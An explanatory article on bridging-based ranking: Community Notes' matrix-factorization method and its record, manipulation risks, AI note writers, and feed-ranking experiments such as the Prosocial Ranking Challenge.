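# Bridging systems: ranking content by agreement across divides

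## What bridging systems are for and how one is specified

A bridging system directs people's attention toward material that increases mutual understanding and trust between groups that usually disagree. Social media feeds, online consultations and well-run public meetings can all be bridging systems. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) gave the research area its name and most of its vocabulary. The best-known working case is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where users write short notes adding context to posts and the platform shows only those that raters with differing viewpoints find helpful.

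Most large feeds instead use engagement-based ranking. A program predicts which posts a user will click, like, comment on, share or linger over, and puts those first. People pay attention to threats and to attacks on rivals, so this can push divisive posts to the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They compared the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Users rated the algorithm's choices as more partisan and more hostile to the other political side (both by 0.24 standard deviations), and angrier (by 0.47). The algorithm's choices also left users feeling worse about the other side, and users did not prefer the political tweets it picked.

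Researchers still dispute whether feeds of this kind make whole societies more polarized. The Twitter audit measured reactions to single tweets, not lasting attitudes. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2022) found that most studies link heavier use of digital media to more polarization. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists several large experiments that altered Facebook and Instagram feeds without changing polarization, along with a later one on Twitter that reduced it. *Consensus or conflict* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies and found stronger evidence that recommender systems shape what people see than that they polarize people.

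Another argument for bridging concerns the incentives of people who produce content. Ovadya (2022) argues in *Bridging-Based Ranking* that politicians and journalists learn to make what a feed's ranking favors, because attention brings them money, power and status. He therefore rejects two popular remedies. A chronological feed rewards whoever posts most, and letting each user pick a ranking may improve what that user sees but does little to change politicians' incentives. The argument is plausible but hard to test, because an experiment on a sample of users leaves producers' incentives almost unchanged.

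Working bridging systems came before the theory. YourView, a non-profit site in Australia, ran in the months before the 2013 federal election. Participants commented for or against policy proposals and voted on one another's comments. A participant's credibility score rose when people who disagreed with them on an issue supported their comments, and support from credible opponents counted for more. Polis, an open-source consultation tool that has informed digital policy in Taiwan, groups participants by how they vote and highlights statements that find agreement across the groups. In May 2022 Ovadya discussed Polis alongside Twitter's early trial of Community Notes and proposed a general method, bridging-based ranking, which orders items by signs that they bridge divides. He admitted that he knew of no perfect public example. In January 2023 he and Thorburn released a draft, later revised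 for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, that extended the idea from ranking to every system that steers attention.

### A property that comes in degrees

Ovadya and Thorburn define the goal of bridging as an increase in "mutual understanding and trust across divides" that makes room for productive conflict, deliberation or cooperation. A system can do this without changing anyone's mind about policy. For example, people often think the other side's beliefs are further from their own than they really are, and a system that corrects this mistake increases mutual understanding.

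The second concept is the attention allocator, meaning any system or person that helps decide what people attend to. A feed allocates attention by assigning posts to a limited number of positions on a screen. A collective response system (software in which many people submit statements and vote on each other's) does so by choosing which statement each participant votes on next and which results everyone sees. A facilitator does so by choosing who speaks. All three have to select, so they all encourage or discourage bridging to some extent, whether or not anyone designed them to. Bridging is also defined by its effects, so a feed full of friendly posts that leaves trust unchanged does not qualify.

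### From data to metrics

A designer specifying a bridging system first needs data on how people respond to things and to each other. Platforms already have records of likes, replies, shares and viewing times. Polis participants can agree, disagree or pass. Facilitators notice how people in the room react, including changes in breathing and silences.

The designer uses the data to build a relation model, which represents who agrees with whom. The model could be, for example, a graph, in which people are points and lines join those who are friends or follow each other, or an opinion space, in which people with similar views are close together. To build an opinion space from a consultation, the designer can record the votes in a table with one row per person and one column per statement, entering +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Each row is a position in a space with one dimension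 per statement, so two people who voted the same way on every statement are at the same point. Polis compresses this table to two dimensions and sorts people into two to five clusters, while Community Notes places raters along a continuum. The choice of model matters because later steps cannot deliberately bridge a divide that the model leaves out.

Signals are the numbers attached to each item and used to rank it. A system can observe a signal directly or predict it before anyone has reacted. Ovadya and Thorburn also distinguish causal signals, where showing the item is known to improve relations, from heuristic signals, where designers only think it does, and most signals in use are heuristic.

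A value model then combines the signals into one score. Suppose a feed scores each post as (1 − w) × E + w × B, where E is predicted engagement, B is a bridging signal and w is the weight on bridging, all between 0 and 1. An angry post has E = 0.9 and B = 0.1, and a conciliatory post has E = 0.6 and B = 0.5. With w at 0.2, the angry post ranks higher, 0.74 to 0.58. With w at 0.6, the conciliatory post ranks higher, 0.54 to 0.42. The order flips at about w = 0.43. Since only the weight changes, it makes little sense to ask whether the software is a bridging system without knowing the weight.

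Finally, the designer needs metrics for judging the whole system over time. A relation metric, such as the average number of dehumanizing remarks per user in a week, measures the state of relations at a given time. A bridging metric measures whether relations are improving or getting worse. If R(t) is the relation metric in week t, the simplest bridging metric is R(t + 1) − R(t), which is why Ovadya and Thorburn compare it to a derivative, or rate of change. The designer needs a bridging metric because the goal is to increase understanding and trust, and a single relation score cannot show an increase. A forum in a country close to civil war may have a very bad score and still be improving every month, while a calm hobby forum slowly gets worse. But an election or a scandal will change R whatever the ranking does, so crediting the system with an improvement requires a controlled comparison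 between users with the new ranking and users without it.

### Three patterns of interaction

Ovadya and Thorburn describe three patterns that could supply the bridging signal. Diverse approval occurs when people who usually disagree approve of the same item. They expect it to correlate with accuracy and good faith, and they think an endorsement from an unexpected source prompts onlookers to reconsider. Response bimodality occurs when ratings cluster at both ends of the scale, which indicates that the item is polarizing and should rank lower. Exposure diversity measures how much people see from sources outside their usual range.

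These measures require different amounts of information. Bimodality needs only a histogram of ratings, with no relation model. However, a dull post that everyone rates three out of five looks fine by this measure, and a U-shaped histogram may reflect taste in music as easily as a social divide. Diverse approval requires some knowledge of who usually disagrees with whom. Exposure diversity records what reached people but not how they reacted to it.

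That last gap is serious because showing people opposing views can backfire. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, offered American Twitter users $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organizations and other prominent figures on the opposing side. Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12 points on a seven-point scale of policy views, and the estimate rose to 0.60 for the 53 who could answer every question about what it had posted. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the effect was too small to distinguish from chance.

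But bridging is not about policy views. In a Facebook field experiment, *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) found that exposure to news from the other side made feelings toward the opposing party less negative but did not change political opinions. The two experiments differ in platform, outcome and source (partisan elites in one, news outlets in the other), and Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they could not identify the mechanism behind their result. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* compared slanted with balanced recommendations on YouTube and found little short-term difference. Exposure to opposing views can evidently help, harm or do nothing, so it is not a suitable signal on its own, but these results do not show that it generally backfires.

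Signals can also come from surveys. For instance, a platform can ask users to rate their feelings toward each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) and link the answers to what they had just seen. Or a classifier can derive a signal from the content itself by estimating how contemptuous or dehumanizing a post is.

Diverse approval is the one of these that designers use most, according to *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025). It can rank proposals differently from majority approval. In a town of 80 Greens and 20 Blues, for example, one proposal might have the support of 76 Greens and no Blues, and another the support of 44 Greens and 12 Blues. The first wins a simple count, 76 percent to 56. But if each proposal's score is its percentage support in the less favorable group, the second wins, 55 percent to zero.

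Whether diverse approval implies agreement on substance depends on what people are asked. Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, and a politician's supporter may find a correction helpful without thinking less of the politician. Polis participants vote on the statement itself, so approval across groups does mean common ground on that statement. Approval does not prove in either case that understanding or trust has grown. Ovadya and Thorburn observe that puppy videos would score very well on diverse approval without improving political debate.

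### Objections to the goal

Even if the signals worked perfectly, some critics would object to bridging with groups that have abhorrent aims or contempt for human rights. Ovadya and Thorburn answer in part that understanding people does not mean converging with them. They leave open when bridging is appropriate, and suggest that the people affected should decide, perhaps through citizens' assemblies, in which a random sample of the public deliberates on an issue. Excluding a group is also awkward in practice, because a relation model learned from behavior will include any large bloc of users until someone removes it.

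A bridging system could also reward a prejudice that both sides share. If left and right both look down on a small minority, a post expressing that contempt could score highly on diverse approval. Ovadya and Thorburn reply that designers may need extra constraints on what a system promotes. They also mention the stricter test of requiring approval from more than two viewpoints, but this protects a minority only if the relation model represents it as a separate group. In a summary of their paper, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute raises the broader worry that bridging could amplify mainstream views at the expense of minority ones.

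Measures of division also don't always move together. Ovadya and Thorburn cite an intervention that lowered partisan animosity but raised support for partisan violence. *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* recounts a milder case, involving a brewery's commercial in which political opponents built a bar together and then talked over a beer. Watching it cut partisan animosity by about half a standard deviation but barely changed antidemocratic attitudes. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars find little evidence connecting dislike of the other party with support for political violence. The usual response is to track several metrics, which exposes conflicts between them but doesn't resolve them. A designer who accepts more tolerance of violence in exchange for warmer feelings is making a moral choice, and probably a bad one.

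The oldest objection is that conflict drives needed change. Clyde (2022) made it in *Algorithmic Systems Designed to Reduce Polarization Could Hurt Democracy, Not Help It*, published in the magazine Tech Policy Press that February in response to an earlier working paper by Ovadya. Clyde compares ranking with mini-publics, small groups of citizens who deliberate for a few days with moderators and experts. He argues that mini-publics are valuable because people leave with opinions they can endorse on reflection, and that an algorithm that picks agreeable posts skips the process that produces such opinions. He doubts that any metric can stand for healthy democracy, and fears that a system optimized hard enough would treat dissent as a defect. He also asks whether climate advocates should soften their news to please everyone.

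In the May paper, Ovadya conceded that heavy-handed bridging might stifle activism, and called for research on telling constructive conflict from destructive conflict and for democratic processes to set the system's goals. He also argued that no ranking is neutral. This is a strong reply to the general complaint about metrics, since a feed must put its posts in some order and every order rewards somebody. But it does not answer the climate example. If a blunt warning wins approval on only one side and a softened version wins it on both, ranking by diverse approval will favor the softened version. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues found a similar effect among 70 million web links shared on Facebook. A naive form of bridging could raise the quality of the sites at the top of the ranking, but it could also push down links on controversial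 topics, where bridging would be most useful.

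## Selecting fact-check notes: the Community Notes method and its record

Community Notes began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, a pilot for Twitter users in the United States. At first a note succeeded if at least 84 percent of its ratings were favorable. A large group of like-minded raters could reach that threshold alone, and at the end of February 2022 Twitter switched to an algorithm that selects notes approved by raters with differing viewpoints. The paper *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) describes the method and Twitter's first tests of it.

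### How the algorithm scores a note

The input is a table of raters and notes, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. (X now also counts "somewhat helpful" as 0.5.) Most cells are empty, because each contributor rates only a few notes. Matrix factorization explains the filled cells by giving each rater and each note a few learned numbers. It predicts the rating that rater u gives note n as

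r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, and i_u is this rater's leniency. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The program infers these positions from which raters rate the same notes alike, without any preset meaning for the line, and in practice they mostly follow left-right politics. The note intercept, i_n, is the helpfulness that viewpoint and leniency do not explain. Community Notes uses this intercept to decide which notes to publish, whereas a film recommender would use the product f_u · f_n to find each user more of what that user likes.

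The program chooses all these numbers to minimize a loss, summed over the observed ratings:

Σ (r_un − r̂_un)² + 0.15 (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 (f_u² + f_n²)

The first part penalizes wrong predictions. The rest penalizes large numbers, intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so one-sided approval counts for little. Suppose that only raters at +0.8 have rated a note, that they all found it helpful, and that μ is 0.17 and their leniency is zero. Then i_n + 0.8 × f_n has to account for the remaining 1 − 0.17 = 0.83. Using the intercept alone would add a penalty of 0.15 × 0.83², or 0.103. Using the factor alone would need f_n to be about 1.04 and would add a penalty of only 0.032. The mixture with the smallest penalty has an intercept of about 0.20 and a factor of about 0.79. More approval from the same side hardly changes this if the raters' own numbers stay fixed.

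With equal penalties of 0.03, the intercept would be about 0.51. If raters at −0.8 also find the note helpful, a factor that improves the prediction for one side worsens it for the other. The intercept then has to account for the ratings, and it rises above 0.7.

In the 2022 version, a note with an intercept of at least 0.40 counted as helpful, and Twitter could show it to everyone. A note at −0.08 or below counted as not helpful, and a note in between needed more ratings. The invented example below uses μ = 0.17 and two raters of average leniency (i_u = 0).

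| | Note intercept | Note factor | Prediction for rater at +0.8 | Prediction for rater at −0.8 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.17 + 0.45 + 0.08 = 0.70 | 0.17 + 0.45 − 0.08 = 0.54 | Published |
| Note B | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.17 + 0.10 + 0.64 = 0.91 | 0.17 + 0.10 − 0.64 = −0.37 | Not published |

The rater at +0.8 prefers note B, and B could win a simple vote if most raters were on that side. B fails here because the model attributes B's support to viewpoint.

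The program runs this calculation twice. The first pass uses notes with at least five ratings and raters with at least ten, and gives every note a provisional label. The program then drops raters whose early ratings matched those labels less than 66 percent of the time, along with people who have written too many poor notes. In the pilot, this removed roughly half of the raters. The second pass uses the remaining ratings to produce the final labels.

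X has since added a good deal to this core. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists extra models for particular topics and groups of raters, and a rule that a note's factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between Stanford and X's Community Notes team, describes further checks. A note now needs at least four helpful ratings from each side of the line. X also looks for groups of accounts with suspiciously similar ratings, and recomputes scores without the most active 0.1 percent of raters.

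### Twitter's tests and the later evidence

Twitter first tested the method with surveys of its users. Each survey showed people a potentially misleading tweet, with or without a note, and asked whether they agreed with the tweet's main claim. In the December 2021 wave of 7,387 people, notes chosen by matrix factorization reduced agreement by 41 percent, compared with 22 percent for notes chosen by supermajority vote. But Twitter used this wave to choose among several algorithms, and choosing the best performer tends to exaggerate its effect. In a new wave of 15,935 people in April 2022, the reduction was about 26 percent. That figure is probably more reliable, although the April wave also included some notes that scored slightly too low for publication.

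The clearest advantage of bridging was that both Democrats and Republicans found the notes it selected more helpful. Compared with the baseline methods' choices, these notes scored about three percentage points higher on perceived helpfulness among Democrats and about ten points higher among Republicans. Twitter then ran an experiment on the live platform, showing notes to some users and hiding them from others. Users who saw the notes were 25 to 34 percent less likely to like or retweet the tweets they were attached to.

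Outside researchers have since studied how accurate notes are and how they affect the spread of posts. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by the team that runs the program at X, summarizes several of these studies. Allen and colleagues judged 97 percent of a sample of notes on COVID-19 vaccines to be entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found 46 percent fewer reposts after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and about doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. The accuracy result is impressive, but it covers a single topic with plenty of official sources to cite.

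How much a note reduces sharing depends heavily on how soon it appears. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that a note attached within 12 hours cuts reposts by about half, while one attached after about 48 hours cuts them by less than a tenth. The average published note appears about 26 hours after the post, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), while reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours. A few very slow notes may inflate that average, but many notes still arrive after most of the sharing is over.

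### Most notes never appear

By January 2025 contributors had written 1.85 million notes. Selvam and colleagues found that 7.9 percent were rated helpful, 4.0 percent were rated not helpful and 88.1 percent still needed more ratings. DiResta (2026), in the Indicator article *Briefing*, gives the same 88 percent for October 2026. The share of posts that get a published note is somewhat higher; *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.55 percent among posts with at least one proposed note.

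Some notes remain undecided because too few people have rated them. Miller and colleagues found that 54 percent of the undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, in effect the minimum for publication, so the bridging rule has hardly been tested on them. The shortage affects small languages most. X publishes 7.76 percent of Greek notes, but Andreou and Sirivianos estimate that it would publish 11.68 percent, slightly above the global rate, if Greek notes received as many ratings as others.

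Other notes get plenty of attention and still fail. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumor that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. It began with a screenshot of the Associated Press website from when the totals were updating. The Associated Press, the governor and law enforcement all disputed the story, and both people and AI programs submitted notes, but none of the notes were published. Requiring agreement across the divide makes published notes more credible, but it also gives each side a near-veto over notes on false claims that matter to it.

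Meta's version has a bigger gap in coverage. The company ended its professional fact-checking program in the United States in 2025 and adopted a system with the same core algorithm. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked up posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Of those on Instagram, 3.0 percent had a note, compared with 20.5 percent of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many posts a day as the old program did, and that its system is young. Meta could be labeling more posts overall while missing most of the ones AFP checked, because volunteers choose different posts than professionals do.

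For *Meta’s election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren’t always fact checks*, Mantzarlis (2026) collected 6,519 notes published in the month before the November 2026 midterm elections. Meta confirmed an average of about 240 a day. A quarter concerned US politics. Some corrected politicians, whom Meta's professional fact-checkers had not been allowed to flag, but many offered opinions or unnecessary context. A count of published notes therefore overstates how much fact-checking the system does.

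### A second divide

The algorithm places every rater on a single line, so it can bridge only one kind of disagreement. For example, two conservatives may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find the same note helpful, they have agreed across that divide, but the algorithm places them on the same side.

Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the core model with two dimensions, using 212.9 million ratings from 1.07 million raters. The first dimension was left-right politics. Adding the second, which they interpret as trust in institutions, improved predictions of ratings the model had not seen. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided raters politically, X had published 71.5 percent of those that were also neutral on the second dimension, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from neutral.

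A second dimension would not necessarily recover the missing notes. Their intercepts were low in both versions of the model, and some may be less helpful. But the two-dimensional model captures their support among people at one end of the trust scale, which the current model loses. Selvam and colleagues defend using a single dimension because extra ones might pick up writing style or humor, and X would then require agreement across divides that don't matter. Their worry is reasonable, but the evidence that the second dimension reflects institutional trust is fairly good, and X could test whether using it improves the choice of notes.

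### Published notes can disappear

X reruns the algorithm as ratings come in. Once a note is public, many more people rate it than the few who first approved it. If the new raters like it less, its intercept can fall below the threshold, and X then takes the note down. This corrects some early mistakes, but it also means that readers who saw a note on a post may later share the post without it.

X now holds back some provisionally successful notes while it gathers more ratings, and uses a model to predict which ones will change status. After two weeks it locks the status. The delay makes statuses more stable, but it slows down notes that already tend to appear too late.

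### Manipulation and conformity

Nobody knows for certain which real notes deserve publication, so Truong and colleagues ran X's open-source code on simulated notes whose true helpfulness they had set. When 2,000 honest raters each rated all 2,000 notes, the algorithm withheld 1.3 percent of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as they are on X, it withheld more than 40 percent, even though every rater was honest.

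Dishonest raters made the results much worse. When about 12 percent of raters always marked down helpful notes, every note the system published was unhelpful. The filter between the two passes removed most dishonest raters when there were few of them, but stopped catching them once there were enough to shift the provisional labels. In other runs, a minority of 5 to 20 percent of raters could suppress helpful notes of one political slant.

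These results come from simulated raters, and a real attack would need many accounts. Twelve percent of the raters in Andreou and Sirivianos's data is about 128,000 accounts. A smaller group could perhaps do similar damage by rating very often or by concentrating on a language with few contributors.

Selvam and colleagues studied the opposite danger, in which a group pushes a poor note over the threshold. In production data, they examined notes that had at least ten ratings and scored below the median. Up to 10.7 percent of these notes would have needed fewer than ten coordinated ratings to reach helpful status. This figure is for the core algorithm alone and doesn't account for X's other safeguards or the extra raters that a newly visible note attracts.

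X responded before the paper came out by adding a check that recomputes each note's score using only ratings X had requested from contributors. It blocks the note if the new score differs too much from the original. Attackers can't choose which notes X asks them to rate, so they would need many more accounts. The check should help most where X can gather enough requested ratings.

Honest contributors may also change how they rate. Since September 2022, X has given each contributor a Rating Impact score, which rises when their ratings match a note's eventual status. Newcomers need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues found that the share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6 to 36.2 percent after the change, and that among 1,202 contributors active both before and after it, the correlation between viewpoint and ratings fell from 0.79 to 0.53. They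 conclude that people in the minority had started to rate as they expected the majority to.

Bertani and colleagues found a similar pattern after the switch to bridging earlier that year but interpreted it more favorably. Contributors' positions became less polarized, and the network of who approved of whose notes split less clearly into two camps. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32 to 39 percent. Independent evaluators rated the later notes higher on average, but the sample had only 160 notes, so the difference could easily have been due to chance.

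It is hard to tell which reading is right, because the algorithm infers people's positions from their ratings. Someone who has become more open-minded looks the same in the data as someone who is rating cautiously to keep their privileges. The distinction matters for bridging because faked agreement is not evidence that a note appeals to both sides.

### AI note writers

In September 2025 X began letting AI programs propose notes. Each program first submits 50 trial notes, which software checks for working links, abusive language and opinion. Once admitted, it receives lists of posts on which users have asked for a note or otherwise signaled doubt. Its daily limit depends on its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of all the notes that count toward its record. A program at 10 percent may submit 50 notes a day, and one at 20 percent may submit 500. Human contributors rate the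 notes, and the usual algorithm selects which ones appear.

*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a related feature in which an experienced contributor flags a post, and a language model drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions.

The most prolific program is X's own Community Writer. According to Miller and colleagues, it first estimates which posts are likely to get a successful note. Two versions of X's language model Grok, one of them trained on Community Notes data, then research the post and draft notes, and a series of filters rejects most drafts. After submission, another model monitors the incoming ratings and deletes notes that seem bound to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 the Community Writer supplied 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of published ones while using 22 percent of all ratings.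 This saves volunteers' time, but a program designed this way will also tend to avoid true corrections that it predicts will divide people.

Comparisons between AI and human writers depend on the sample. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) covered the first seven months and found that 18.0 percent of AI notes reached helpful status, against 8.9 percent of human notes. Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) field-tested a single AI writer and found the reverse, with 13.07 percent of its notes reaching helpful status against 18.02 percent of human notes. This AI writer posted later than the human writers, so its notes collected fewer ratings. Miller and colleagues report that it did better than the human average once the analysis adjusted for this. AI notes seem at least competitive with typical human notes, though the best human contributors still do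 better than many AI writers.

The share of notes written by AI accounts has grown quickly. Soon after the launch, Columbia Journalism Review reported that eight AI accounts wrote between 5 and 10 percent of the notes visible each day. By May 2026, Indicator found eight accounts writing 50.3 percent, and believed that hobbyists and researchers ran them. Miller and colleagues then disclosed that X operated the Community Writer accounts. DiResta counted six of these accounts, which wrote 55 percent of all published notes in September 2026.

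DiResta, who runs a competing AI writer, argues that X has taken back much of the power it promised to give users. About 9 percent of the X accounts' notes succeed, roughly the same rate as other leading programs, so the company's advantage seems to lie more in scale and access than in quality. Its program produced about 240,000 drafts in June, and it can use Grok and search X for free, while outsiders have to pay.

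Miller and colleagues answer that the Community Writer uses the same public interface and is subject to the same limits as its rivals, that its code is open, and that users' requests determine which posts it is given. They also stress that human raters still decide what appears. This guards against X publishing whatever it likes, but it protects less against X's software shaping which corrections people consider, because raters cannot approve a note that nobody has proposed. Among posts with a published note in June 2026, 42 percent had no note proposed by a human writer, and 30 percent had none proposed by an AI.

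## Ranking a social media feed for approval across divides

Community Notes decides whether to publish a note, and everyone who opens the post sees the same note. A feed is different for each user, and every post that moves up pushes another down, so a political post competes with family photographs and football results. The platform also earns money from the time people spend on it, so a ranking that bridges well but bores users reduces its revenue.

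Platforms don't ask feed users whether a post is helpful, so they have to work from clicks, likes and replies, which mix approval with anger. A study described in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* found that people on X often reply to posts that clash with their own values. X counts these replies as engagement and shows them more posts like those.

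### Choosing a signal

The most direct bridging signal is observed approval, meaning actual likes from users who usually disagree. It requires no analysis of the text, which Ovadya considered an advantage in the Belfer Center's *Can Algorithmic Recommendation Systems Be Good For Democracy?* (2022), because software often handles local languages poorly in the places where divisive ranking does the most harm. But a new post has no likes yet, and people on opposite sides may never see the same posts.

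A language model can predict approval before anyone reacts to a post, for instance by estimating how an average Republican and an average Democrat would rate it. These predictions may reflect stereotypes of each party as much as its members' views.

Text classifiers score a post by its wording, without using data on who approves of it. Google's Jigsaw unit has added classifiers for curiosity, compassion, reasoning and similar qualities to its Perspective API, a service that many sites use to detect abusive comments. Stray and colleagues dropped a classifier for nuance after finding that it mostly measured comment length. Classifiers may also give high scores to posts that are courteous but completely one-sided.

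The designer then has to decide whether to use the scores to reorder the posts already in a user's feed or to insert new ones. Reordering keeps the posts the platform had already chosen, but it achieves little if none of them appeal to people across divides. Inserting new posts avoids that problem, but it shows users posts from accounts they never chose to follow.

Personalization also makes it less obvious which divide to bridge. *Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) proposes moving up posts that people approve of across the internal divisions of the communities each user belongs to. A trade unionist's feed might then favor posts that both younger and older union members value, whatever the two national parties think of them.

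### Why cat videos win

Suppose a feed again scores each post as (1 − w) × engagement + w × bridging. An angry political post has an engagement value of 0.9 and a bridging value of 0.1, a fair-minded political post has 0.6 for both, and a cat video has 0.8 for engagement and 0.9 for bridging.

| Weight on bridging (w) | Angry post | Fair-minded post | Cat video |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
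| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

The cat video takes first place at about w = 0.11, and the fair-minded post overtakes the angry one at w = 0.375. No weight puts the fair-minded post above the cat video. Cat videos appeal to people of all parties, so a feed that rewards broad approval can reduce hostility simply by showing less politics.

One remedy is to compare political posts only with each other. With no weight on bridging, the angry post ranks first, the cat video second and the fair-minded post third. The feed can keep the video in second place and rank the two political posts against each other for first and third. Above w = 0.375, the fair-minded post moves to first and the angry post to third, and the user sees as much politics as before.

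The program must then recognize political posts, which it can do fairly well. A classifier that Stray and colleagues used classified about 89 percent of test posts correctly. The remedy still lets a bland political post outrank a blunt one on a more important subject, so the bias against controversial topics remains.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on real feeds around the 2024 US presidential election. They chose three through a competition among researchers and added two of their own. Participants installed a browser extension that sent the top posts from Facebook, X and Reddit to the researchers' server, which returned an altered feed. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged, so that every group had the same delay. The experiment ran from September 2024 through February 2025,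 and the sample was the 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week.

The main outcome was affective polarization, or dislike of the opposing political side. Participants rated each party's voters on a feeling thermometer from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who rated their own side 75 and the other side 35 had a gap of 40 degrees, which was about the average here. The researchers combined this gap with the gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each party.

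Averaged over the five rankings, this index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a small change that chance alone would rarely produce. The thermometer gap fell by about 1.5 degrees, so a gap of 40 degrees became one of 38.5. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-run American increase of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the fall is enough to offset two and a half years of rising polarization. The standard error was 0.79 degrees, so the thermometer result alone leaves some doubt about whether there was any change.

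The table gives the result for each ranking, with standard errors in brackets. The true effect usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

| Ranking | Change to the feed | Polarization index (standard deviations) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments with constructive qualities | −0.015 (0.019) | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moves down insults, threats and outrage | −0.042 (0.017) | +0.48 |
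| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 (0.019) | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones both parties should value | −0.011 (0.018) | −0.51 |
| Add News | Inserts posts from 95 reliable news outlets of varied slant | −0.044 (0.017) | +0.19 |

Only two rankings had a clear effect of their own. The difference between the two classifier-based rankings could be due to chance, and Add News did just as well without demoting anything, so the results don't show that demoting hostility matters more than promoting constructive posts.

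Stray and colleagues report that, averaged over all five rankings, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X. But these figures almost exactly match the results for the two classifier-based rankings combined, and a simple average of the five separate estimates for X gives a gain of only 0.13 minutes. Still, most of the rankings reduced time spent only slightly, if at all, and four of the five increased it on X. This is evidence against the assumption that a less divisive feed must lose its audience.

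Users reported slightly worse experiences. An index covering useful learning, meaningful connections and harmful content fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of two rankings, Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Stray and colleagues suggest that these rankings may have removed posts people valued and replaced them with posts from unfamiliar accounts. But Diverse Approval did the same and had no clear effect on experience. In the project's newsletter, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers two other explanations: the rankings had no round of user testing, and news about the other side may be depressing.

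The experiment found no clear effect on well-being, empathy for the other party, news knowledge, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. General trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. The lack of a clear effect on empathy matters most for bridging, because the empathy questions were about seeing things from the other party's point of view, which is closer to mutual understanding than a thermometer rating is.

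### The arm that tested diverse approval

Diverse Approval was the closest of the five rankings to the method behind Community Notes. It replaced each political post with another political post expected to appeal to both parties, and added more such posts if politics made up less than 15 percent of the feed. This kept it from replacing politics with cat videos and other apolitical posts that both parties like.

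Its estimated effect on polarization was −0.011 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.018, so the true effect could be as large as that of the best rankings, zero, or slightly harmful. Participants also spent about half a minute less on X each day, a drop of roughly a sixth.

However, the feed used predicted approval rather than actual approval from Republicans and Democrats. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored each post from 1 to 5 for how valuable, interesting and engaging an average member of each party would find it. A post qualified if both scores were at least 3, and the feed favored posts whose lower score was highest. The researchers did not systematically check these scores against real people's opinions, so the result is weak evidence of how a feed based on observed approval would perform.

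The drop in time spent on X is also hard to interpret. The replacement posts came from one pool shared by all users, which consisted largely of posts by politicians, civil society groups and news outlets with little slant. Participants may have spent less time on X because the posts were no longer chosen for them. A platform that personalized the selection from its full stock of posts might avoid much of the drop.

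### Other feed experiments

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) ran a shorter experiment focused on hostility, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. After observing X users for three days, they altered the users' feeds for a week in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including partisan animosity and support for political violence, and flagged any post that expressed at least four. Some participants saw flagged posts much lower in their feeds, while others saw more of them. Each group had its own control group, and 1,256 people finished the experiment.

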